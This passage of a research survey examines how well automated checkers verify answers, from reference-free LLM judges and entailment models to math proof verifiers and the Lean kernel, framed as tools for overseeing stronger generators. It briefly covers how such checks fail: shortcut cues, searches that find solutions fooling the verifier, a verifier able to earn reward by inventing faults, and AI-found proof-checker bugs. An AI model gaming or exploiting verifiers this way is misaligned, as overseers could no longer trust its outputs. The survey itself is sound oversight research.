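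Opus did worst on questions that compared materials or asked about trends over several years. On these, its kappa was at most 0.09 without a reference, no better than chance, and about 0.9 with one. A model is unlikely to have memorised the statistics these questions ask for, and nobody can work them out from the question and answer alone. Opus is far stronger than the judges in *No Free Labels*, so using a stronger judge does not solve the problem when that judge cannot answer the question either.

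### How both findings can be true

The two lines of research partly concern different kinds of question. The invented facts were single statements that the models had read in training, so a model could recognise one it couldn't yet produce. Many of the finance questions required a calculation whose result the judge had probably never seen, so it couldn't rely on recognition.

The computational gap helps little with such questions, because it depends on checking being easier than solving. One of the finance questions concerns a two-year telephone lease that starts on 1 April, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The task is to work out how the lease affects the accounts for the year ending in December. The total of $21,000 is $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for nine months. Only $3,000 has been paid, so the accounts must include another $4,875. A judge given only the figure $4,875 has to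 repeat the whole calculation to check it, and if it hasn't learned the accounting rule, it will probably make the same mistake it would make when answering the question itself. A candidate answer that includes its working gives the judge more to check, as with solutions in mathematics.

The findings also differ in what they average over. A judge can verify answers more accurately overall than it generates them, yet verify poorly on the questions it can't answer. Suppose a judge can answer 70% of a set of questions. On those it accepts 98% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, and on the rest it accepts 65% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. If half the candidate answers in each group are wrong, its verification accuracy is 98% on the first group and 60% on the second, or about 87% overall. That is well above the 70% of questions it can answer, but only slightly above the 85% it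 would get by judging correctly when it knows the answer and guessing at random otherwise.

People who want a checker for oversight need it mostly for the hard questions in that second group, because they have other ways to check easy answers. The generator may also be stronger than the checker, which makes it more likely that a question is too hard for the checker. If 20% of the generator's answers to these hard questions are correct, only 27% of the answers that the judge in this example accepts are correct.

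## Entailment models that check an answer against a source text

A judge that can't answer a question from memory may still be able to check an answer against a text that contains the information. It has to decide whether the text supports the answer, a relation called textual entailment. A text entails a statement if a reader can infer the statement from it. The text is called the premise and the statement the hypothesis. For example, "The 9:40 from Paris reaches Marseille at 13:02" entails "The 9:40 from Paris reaches Marseille before 2 pm" and contradicts "The 9:40 from Paris reaches Marseille at 13:12". It is neutral about whether the train has a restaurant car. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

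An answer such as "13:02" isn't a statement, so no text can entail it. The checker first has to combine the answer with the question to form a statement, then compare that statement with the source.

### The Answer Validation Exercise

The Spanish university UNED organised a contest on this task from 2006 to 2008 at CLEF, a European forum for comparing language systems. UNED's *Answer Validation Exercise* explains that each competing program received a question, a question-answering system's answer and the passage that system had supplied as support. The program had to validate the answer if it was correct and the passage supported it, and reject it if it was wrong or the passage gave too little evidence. A rejected answer could therefore still be correct.

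In the first year, the organisers wrote a pattern for each question by hand. "What is Atlantis" became "Atlantis is", followed by a gap for the answer. The passage seldom repeated the completed sentence word for word. For example, one question asked who Yasser Arafat was, and the answer was "Palestine Liberation Organization Chairman". In the passage, a news sentence, President Clinton appealed to "Palestine Liberation Organization Chairman Yasser Arafat". No verb links the man to the post, but a reader infers the link from the title before his name. Eleven groups entered that year, and those that reported using formal logic did best in the languages they tackled.

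Most of the answers that validators had to check were wrong, because the question-answering systems of the time were weak. *Evaluating Answer Validation in multi-stream Question Answering* therefore scored validators on precision and on the share of correct answers they accepted, rather than on accuracy. In the 2007 contest, only 21 of the 195 English answers with a clear human verdict were correct. The best validator accepted 71% of the correct answers, but only 44% of the answers it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 11% of the wrong answers, which is not especially high, so its precision was low mainly because so few of the answers were correct.

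Validators could also choose among the answers of several systems. In CLEF's 2006 Spanish evaluation, 17 systems answered the same 190 questions. The best system got 53% right, but a perfect choice among their answers would have raised that to 87%. In *Improving Question Answering by Combining Multiple Systems via Answer Validation*, Téllez-Valero, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues had a validator go through the answers and return the first one it accepted. In *Towards Multi-Stream Question Answering Using Answer Validation* (2010), the same group used an improved validator that gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1.

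| How the final answer was chosen | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Best single system | 53% |
| First accepted answer, in random order | 51% |
| First accepted answer, most accurate systems first | 57% |
| Most frequent answer, if at least two systems gave it | 58% |
| Highest confidence | 58% |
| Highest confidence, but no answer unless it exceeds 0.5 | 63% |
| Perfect choice | 87% |

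The first validator accepted 73% of correct answers, but just 52% of the answers it accepted were correct. Going through the answers in random order and taking the first one it accepted was therefore slightly worse than relying on the best system alone. The rise from 58% to 63% came from questions that the document collection could not answer, for which the right response was to return nothing.

The improved validator cut the passage down to the fragment around the answer, then counted how many words of each type the fragment did and did not share with the question and answer. It also checked whether the answer was of the right kind, such as a number for "how many", but it didn't analyse meaning in any depth. For the question "Which country did Iraq invade in 1990?" and the answer "Kuwait", the fragment was "Iraqi invasion of Kuwait". The year 1990 appears nowhere in the passage, so the passage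 supports the claim that Iraq invaded Kuwait but not the date.

One of the two most informative features was an answer's similarity to the other systems' answers. This is a form of voting that ignores the passage, so the validator must have accepted some answers as supported partly because other systems gave similar ones.

### From a question and an answer to a premise and a hypothesis

By 2021, language models could do both the rewriting and the comparison. In *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) built a checker in four steps and illustrated them with a question about who plays the bad guy in the TV series *The Good Place*.

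A question-answering model extracts the answer "Ted Danson" from a Wikipedia passage. A second model, a version of Google's T5 with 3 billion parameters, turns the question and answer into the hypothesis "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place." Another copy of T5 creates the premise by rewriting the sentence that contains the answer so that it makes sense by itself, changing "The series" to "The series The Good Place". RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, then estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis.

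Chen and colleagues use a single sentence because most entailment models learn from short premises, and because a whole passage contains much irrelevant text. They need to rewrite the sentence because one that begins "The work, which is attributed to..." can't show who wrote *The Art of War* unless the title replaces "The work". On two of the study's five datasets, though, the full passage worked better than the rewritten sentence.

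One study started with a version of RoBERTa trained on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The test used SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. Without having trained on SQuAD, the model rejected 78.5% of the answers that a question-answering model gave to those questions, and accepted 82.5% of the reference answers to the answerable ones.

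For the main experiment, they created training data by running about 191,000 questions from Natural Questions through the first three steps. They labelled each pair "entailed" if the question-answering model had answered correctly and "not entailed" if it had not, then mixed these pairs with an equal number from MNLI.

Chen and colleagues tested selective answering, in which a system answers only the questions it is most confident about. When the question-answering model answered the fifth of questions it was most confident about, its F1 averaged 81.6 across five datasets. Ranking the questions by a combination of that confidence and the entailment probability raised F1 to 87.1, which removes about 30% of the shortfall from a perfect score. The entailment model alone did no better than the question-answering model's own confidence, so the two scores must have caught partly different mistakes.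 Models trained only on existing entailment data did worse.

Chen and colleagues find that entailment models can check answers against a source text, with two caveats. Training the model on data made from questions and answers helps, since results without such data were weak. The information needed to answer a question fully also may not match what a dataset's annotators accepted as an answer.

### Correct answers without support

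The second caveat applies to the Ted Danson example. His name matches the reference answer, so a paraphrase matcher like BEM would accept it. But in the premise, his character, Michael, appears only as the designer of a heaven-like utopia who welcomes the heroine to the afterlife. Nothing in the premise identifies him as the bad guy, and the entailment model rejects the answer.

When asked who developed the central processing unit, the system again gave the reference answer, John von Neumann. The sentence it relied on is about his distributing a paper called *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* in June 1945 and does not mention a processor. Chen and colleagues argue that a checker should reject such an answer, because a user who read the passage would find no reason to believe the answer.

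Of 300 apparent errors examined, 100 from each of three datasets, 220 were cases where the checker rejected an answer that matched the reference. In 67 of these, the passage was the wrong one, as with von Neumann. In 31, the information was elsewhere in the passage but missing from the premise. The entailment model was mistaken in 109, and faulty rewriting caused the remaining 13. In the other 80 apparent errors, the checker accepted an answer that did not match the reference. The fault in 49 of those lay with the reference, which was wrong, incomplete or worded differently from the answer.

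Nearly all the wrong passages came from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which take their passages from Wikipedia and other web pages. Wrong passages were rare in SQuAD 2.0, whose annotators could see the passage while they worked.

These cases also make the F1 result harder to interpret, because F1 compares answers with references. Rejecting the von Neumann answer lowers the score, even though a checker that looks for support should reject it. The training labels also depended on whether the answer was correct, not on whether the premise supported it, so they probably taught the model to accept some unsupported answers.

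### Accepting whatever shares the same words

An entailment model can score well without using the meaning of either text. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI label a hypothesis as entailed just because its words appear in the premise. This shortcut usually gives the right label in MNLI, where 2,158 of the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise are entailments and 261 are not.

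The HANS test contains 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates. In half of the templates the premise entails the hypothesis. In the other half it doesn't, even though every word of the hypothesis still appears in the premise. The table gives BERT's accuracy for the three kinds of overlap in the test, where guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of overlap | Example without entailment | Accuracy when entailed | Accuracy when not entailed |
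|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

BERT had scored 84% on MNLI's own test, but on HANS it labeled nearly every pair as entailment. When the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", it got none of the non-entailed pairs right. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs. Three people with a background in linguistics averaged 97%.

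Relying on word overlap is particularly harmful in an answer checker. Suppose the passage is "The doctor was paid by the actor", the question is "Who paid the actor?" and the answer is "the doctor". Every word of the hypothesis, "The doctor paid the actor", appears in the passage, so such a checker wrongly accepts it. Systems that take their answers from a passage produce many hypotheses like this, whether the answers are right or wrong.

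McCoy and colleagues largely removed the weakness by adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, which raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to 100% after rounding. But BERT did not always learn the general rule. When the added examples included passive sentences that don't entail the hypothesis but none that do, BERT scored 0% on those that do, apparently because it had learned that a passive premise never entails anything.

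Small classifiers still have the problem if they train only on the usual data. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with standard training gets 1% to 10% of the non-entailed HANS cases right, depending on the kind of overlap, and 52% of the whole test. The most effective method against such shortcuts raised the overall figure to 65%.

### Judging the claim without the evidence

A checker can also ignore the source altogether. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found this in models trained on FEVER, a dataset that pairs claims with Wikipedia evidence that supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They trained BERT on the claims alone, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, about 8 points below a leading system that used the evidence. Always giving the same verdict would score 33.3%.

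A model could often predict the verdict from the wording of the claim. Annotators had produced false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in claims labelled "refutes", as were 87% of the occurrences of "refused to". BERT might also have recognised false claims using knowledge from its training on Wikipedia. To separate the two explanations, Schuster and colleagues trained an older model with random word representations, which carry no knowledge of the world. It scored 54.1%, compared with 57.3% when its word representations came from a large body of text. Most of the advantage over always giving the same verdict must therefore come from phrasing, at least in that model.

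They then designed a test in which the claim alone doesn't help predict the verdict. One original pair has the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that describes him as English. The researchers wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence make him American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a model that reads only claims scores 50%. The full test has 956 pairs.

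The leading system fell from 81.8% on the ordinary test to 58.7% on this one, and BERT with access to the evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. As with swapped reference answers, a model could also fail because its stored knowledge contradicts the altered evidence. But ESIM, an older model with much less stored knowledge, dropped by a similar amount, from 80.8% to 55.9%, which suggests that phrasing was the main cause.

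Giving less weight to the telltale phrases in training raised BERT's score to only 61.6%. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), another correction raised BERT's score from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered its score on the ordinary test by 3.6 points. These models still made some use of the evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 88.9% on FEVER with the evidence, but this is much less impressive given that it scored 61.5% from the claim alone.

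### Whether current models still use such cues

The evidence on large current models is less direct. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns, or all the verbs, from standard entailment tests and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. Without nouns, a reader can rarely tell what a sentence is about, so a model that depended on the full meaning should lose most of its advantage. The table shows results for MNLI and for ANLI, a harder set that people wrote to fool earlier models.

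| Model | MNLI accuracy | Advantage kept without nouns | Advantage kept without verbs | ANLI accuracy | Advantage kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 81% | 56.1% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% | 63.6% | 23% |

The large models kept less of their advantage on MNLI than the fine-tuned classifier did, but they still kept between a third and over half of it when all nouns were removed. Some of this may be legitimate, because a remaining "not" can be enough to reveal a contradiction, but the models may also have memorized some examples, since MNLI has been public for years. The result also depends on the scoring. DeepSeek's figure is 49% with an adjustment for its tendency to default to one verdict when words are missing, and 22% without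 the adjustment.

A model that can use leftover cues doesn't necessarily rely on them when it has the complete text. The large judge in Kumar and colleagues' experiment was much more accurate when it had the source text, so large judges can use sources. BERT's extreme failures on HANS are therefore a poor guide to how a current large judge behaves, but the large judge's score on an ordinary entailment test is still likely to overstate how carefully it compares a claim with its evidence.

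### When the checker has to find the source

The checkers described so far were given their source passage. A checker that searches for its own evidence can handle more questions but can also fail to find what it needs. Feng and colleagues' trivia grader is a recent example, but its results don't measure the quality of its evidence separately, because it uses its Wikipedia note only when an answer doesn't match the reference.

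Search agents, which are language models that look things up over many steps, can do the same task. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and find the evidence most relevant to it. The agent must then decide whether that evidence supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it unresolved, and abstain if the evidence is insufficient. These are the three classes used in natural language inference. A judge grades the agent's final answer against a benchmark answer, so the score does not measure whether the evidence was adequate.

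Error analyses of agents that answer questions suggest that finding the evidence is harder than using it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 4,980 runs of six agents and divided the errors by whether the agent had found the necessary evidence. For five of the six agents, most errors came from not finding it. Sometimes the agent never reached a relevant document, and sometimes it found part of the evidence but missed the decisive part. All six agents searched with the same retrieval model, and the study attributes the failures to their queries.

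A checker has one advantage over these agents because it can search for the candidate answer, but the results can mislead it. A search for "John von Neumann central processing unit" will probably return pages about von Neumann whether or not he is the right answer, and a checker that relies on shared words would then find plenty of apparent support for him.

A checker that abstains or rejects whenever evidence is missing will fail to accept some correct answers because the search failed. Suppose the search finds a sufficient passage for 80% of correct answers and the checker accepts 95% of those. It then accepts 76% of correct answers, and even perfect judgment of the passages would raise that only to 80%. A checker that uses stored knowledge when evidence is missing will accept more correct answers, but its verdict no longer shows that a source supports them. Reporting "insufficient evidence"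 separately from "incorrect" partly solves this problem, because a person can then search again.

### Supported by a source, or true

An answer that passes such a check is supported by one particular source, assuming the checker made no mistake. The answer may still be false, because the source may be wrong or out of date. Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title. The claim was true until she won in July 2019, and a checker with an old copy of her Wikipedia page would still accept it.

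An answer that an entailment model accepts can be false because the source doesn't support it or because the source itself is wrong. Suppose that 95% of accepted answers have support, and that the source is right in 90% of those cases. Then 85.5% of accepted answers are both supported and true. Some of the unsupported 5% may also be true, so the total share of true answers is between 85.5% and 90.5%. A better entailment model can raise the share of accepted answers that have support, but it doesn't affect how often the source is right.

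A checker can only get full marks on Schuster and colleagues' test by accepting some false statements, because the right verdict depends on whether the evidence supports the claim rather than whether the claim is true. For example, Tim Roth is English, but when the evidence describes him as American, the right verdict on the claim that he is an American actor is "supported".

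## Verifiers that read solutions and proofs in mathematics

Each step of a worked solution in mathematics either follows from the problem and the earlier steps or does not. A checker that reads the steps, which researchers usually call a verifier, can therefore in principle tell whether a solution is right without an outside source or a reference answer, even if it has not seen the problem before. The labels a verifier learned from strongly affect how closely it reads the steps.

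### Learning from final answers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems they had commissioned. A typical problem is to work out how many cookies each person gets when 16 people share four batches of two dozen equally. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, but the GPT-3 models of the time often got them wrong.

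The researchers first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the 7,500 training problems. They stopped after two passes through the data because its solutions became too alike with more training. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. The researchers labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right, even if its steps were wrong. A second GPT-3 model, the verifier, learned to predict this label from the problem and the solution, updating its estimate after every token. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score.

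With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain equivalent to making the model about 30 times larger. All the test problems were new to the verifier, so it can't have matched solutions to stored labels for the same problems. GPT-judge, by contrast, had trained on every question it graded.

The verifier could still memorise labels in training, and this seems to have happened when there were few training problems. It brought no benefit in that case, and Cobbe and colleagues think it learned the right answers to those problems before it learned what correct reasoning looks like. A version that gave only one estimate, at the end of the solution, also overfitted sooner than the version that gave one after every token.

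Even the successful verifiers may not have checked the steps thoroughly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. If verifying required redoing the mathematics, a small verifier should have been poor at judging a large generator's solutions. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones.

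### Faulty reasoning that ends well

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4. A label based only on the final answer marks this solution as correct, so a verifier trained on such labels learns that crossing out digits is acceptable.

The verifier learns how often solutions of a given kind end in the right answer. If solutions with a certain flaw did so 80% of the time in training, the best prediction for a solution with that flaw is 0.8, so it will pass a threshold of 0.5. Solutions score highest when their flaws seldom affected the answer in training, but the same flaws, such as assuming that a pattern continues, may lead to a wrong answer on another problem.

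The problem is worse when flawed solutions are more likely to reach the right answer by luck. Suppose 40% of a generator's solutions are sound and the rest are flawed. If 2% of the flawed solutions reach the right number by accident, about 3% of the solutions labelled correct are flawed. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and half the flawed solutions get it right, the figure is 43%.

These labels can also penalise a verifier for correctly rejecting faulty reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues print an example in which the verifier gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning, but their labels counted that score as a mistake because the final answer was right.

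Proof problems have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often produce invalid proofs and are poor at checking proofs, accepting ones with obvious logical flaws.

### Choosing among many samples

Giving the verifier more solutions to choose from does not always help. Results for Cobbe and colleagues' smaller model improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then got worse. They attribute the decline to the search eventually finding solutions that fool the verifier.

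Returning the highest-scoring of N solutions means accepting only about the top 1/N by score. This works as long as the solutions with the very highest scores are more likely to be right than those just below them, which apparently stopped being true when N exceeded 400. Taking a vote on the final answer among several top-scoring solutions made the system less dependent on a single score. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

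A system can instead keep the pass mark fixed and sample solutions until the verifier accepts one. The chance that the returned solution is correct is then the precision from the first section, pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), however many attempts the search takes.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. If the generator solves a problem 30% of the time, 79% of the solutions the verifier accepts are correct. If the generator solves it 1% of the time, only 8% are. On the harder problem, the generator needs 100 attempts on average to produce a correct solution, but the verifier accepts a solution after about nine.

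Sampling doesn't change the precision on any one problem, but it can lower the precision over a whole set. Suppose half the problems are the easier kind and half are the harder kind.

| | One attempt per problem | Sampling until accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct accepted solution | 14% | 44% |
| Problems with a wrong accepted solution | 8% | 56% |
| Problems with no accepted solution | 78% | 0% |
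| Precision | 62% | 44% |

With one attempt per problem, most of the hard problems drop out because the verifier accepts nothing, but with unlimited attempts it eventually accepts a solution to every one of them, usually a wrong one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes a related point about training sets built from accepted solutions. Although the precision formula doesn't contain the number of samples, heavy sampling lets in solutions that would have been excluded with fewer samples.

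Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system in the table is beneficial on balance with one attempt per problem but harmful with unlimited attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same trade-off for computer programs, with incomplete sets of tests as the verifier. When they counted the harm from accepting incorrect programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They conclude that no amount of resampling can make a weak model as accurate as a sufficiently strong model is in a single attempt.

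### When the verifier's errors are not independent

The calculation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong solution. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same formula and states the assumption as independence between the verifier's errors and the generator's, given whether a solution is correct.

A verifier's failures on different solutions to the same problem tend to be correlated, because a generator tends to repeat its mistakes on a problem and a verifier that misses a mistake once will probably miss it again. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verification failures on eight solutions to the same problem, though they note that some of this may come from the problem's difficulty.

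*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore lets the false acceptance rate vary from case to case. As an extreme example, suppose the average rate is 0.1 because the verifier accepts every wrong solution on a tenth of the problems and none on the rest. If the generator solves each problem 30% of the time, sampling until the verifier accepts a solution always gives a correct one on the other problems, but only 28% of the time on that tenth. Overall, 93% of the accepted solutions are correct, compared with the 79% calculated from the average rate. But all the errors fall in that tenth, and the verdict doesn't show which problems belong to it. If the generator solves those problems only 1% of the time, more than 99% of the solutions accepted there are wrong.

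According to the same paper, a verifier can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. A false acceptance rate measured on planted errors may therefore be much too low.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the checking of criticisms

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a verifier on expert grades instead of final answers. They collected 17,503 competition problems, most of which required a proof, and had one of their models write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

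The verifier reads the problem, the proof and the grading rules, but no reference proof. It lists the faults it finds, then gives a score. In training, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.

Under this reward, a verifier can earn the full reward on a bad proof by giving the right low score and inventing a fault to justify it. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same by checking whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

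Judging a criticism is easier than finding a fault, because a criticism points to a particular place. If the criticism is that step 4 divides by x − y, which may be zero, the meta-verifier only has to check whether step 4 does this and whether x can equal y. The verifier had to search the whole proof to find the fault.

With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. Part of the improvement may be an artefact, since the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it.

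The researchers then trained a generator with the verifier's score as its main reward. They had noticed that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they also had the new generator criticise its own proof, and based 24% of its reward on this self-assessment. The reward was higher for identifying a real flaw than for claiming that a flawed proof was correct.

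As the generator improved, its proofs became harder for people to label. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure that runs the verifier many times on each proof. If the meta-verifier confirms, by majority vote, enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to a person or are discarded. This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks, but they give no figure. The procedure fails when every analysis misses a flaw, because the proof then enters the training data as correct and the next verifier learns to accept that flaw.

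For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It revised the best proofs using the criticisms in those analyses, stopping when one proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
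| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. On all 20 problems that it fully solved, the proof had passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model could usually identify the real faults in its own proof. This is encouraging because such a long search gives a wrong proof many chances to pass by mistake. But 20 proofs are too few to estimate a low error rate. Even if one in ten proofs that passed every check were wrong, there would be about a 12% chance that all 20 were correct.

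### How well other models check proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested general models as verifiers on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Experts had read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. The table shows five of the models. In the second-to-last column, a rejection counts only if the model's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis.

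| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% | 2.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 51.5% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% | 1.6 |

If half the proofs are valid, about 75% of the proofs that GPT-5.5 accepts are valid, compared with about 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. These rates would probably be higher on ordinary proofs, because the test included only proofs on which repeated runs of a smaller verifier disagreed. The results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

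A correct rejection didn't always mean that the model had found the error. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but about a quarter of those rejections came with an explanation that did not match the experts'. A test that counts only verdicts cannot detect this weakness, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to fix.

In one analysis of its mistakes when checking proofs, GPT-5.5 had rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all over conventional omissions, notation or other matters that did not affect the argument. It had also accepted 112 invalid proofs. Two thirds of these contained a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and most of the rest were incomplete or had a similar structural fault. Yet GPT-5.5 made relatively few errors of these kinds in its own proofs.

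Skill at writing proofs does not reliably predict skill at checking them. On 31 problems used for both tasks, better provers were clearly better at rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to be worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49). Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the second-best undergraduate proofs of any model Kong and colleagues tested, but was one of the most lenient verifiers.

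Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, read verifiers' explanations closely and found two ways in which verifiers miss errors. Sometimes a verifier repeats the flawed step and declares it valid. In other cases, it supplies a missing argument itself and approves the proof as if the argument had been there all along. One of the paper's prompts makes use of the second tendency by instructing the model to repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

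A verifier's accuracy depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. Across three sets of olympiad-level proofs, Naik and colleagues measured average balanced accuracies from 76.6% for a small Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a prompt requiring strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by as much as 27 points, because the model rejected many correct proofs. On one of the sets, the small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2% when it was run 12 times with varied prompts and a proof was accepted only if at least eight runs approved it.

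Price is also a poor guide to a verifier's reliability. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open models agreed with human pass-or-fail grades about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. This fits the table, where the open DeepSeek model comes close to GPT-5.5 and is a more discriminating verifier than Gemini or Claude.

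A reference proof helps, but less than it does with short answers. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had models grade the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. Two experts agreed at 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. Some small models did worse with the reference, apparently because they couldn't follow it. Planting errors let the researchers control what went wrong in each proof, but the results don't show how often the same models would miss errors that a generator makes naturally.

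### Running the same verifier eight times

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting the proof only if all eight runs did. Without this rule, the verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of invalid ones. If the eight verdicts had been independent, the rule would have cut these figures to about 19% and less than 0.001%, but they fell only to 79.4% and 15.0%.

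The runs evidently agreed on nearly every proof. That is why the rule had so little effect on valid proofs, and also why it left most of the wrong acceptances in place. The gap between 15% and almost nothing is far too large to be chance, even with only 94 proofs. Passing 64 checks, as DeepSeek's best proofs did, is likewise much weaker evidence than passing 64 independent checks would be.

Splitting up the proof is another way to use more checks. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a model rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A verifier then checks each block separately, so it can't rely on an assumption from elsewhere in the proof unless the block includes it. This structure comes from formal proofs, but a language model still translates the proof and judges the blocks.

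### A checker that only follows rules

A formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks them. The kernel is not a trained model. It accepts a step if and only if the rules allow it, so persuasive writing does not affect the verdict.

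Unless Lean's kernel has a bug, its false acceptance rate for the statement it is given is zero, so its precision is 100% at any base rate above zero. A generator that finds a valid proof once in a million attempts can safely keep trying until Lean accepts one, but with a learned verifier it would almost certainly return a bad proof first.

However, Lean can check only proofs written in its formal language, so it rejects even correct proofs written in ordinary language. Someone has to translate them, which used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI has made translation much faster. Hales reports that Anthropic's system took 11 days in 2026 to produce 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem.

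Kernels have bugs, and AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike of bug discoveries in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, on the assumption that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof of its own reliability. He says he has never seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being told to.

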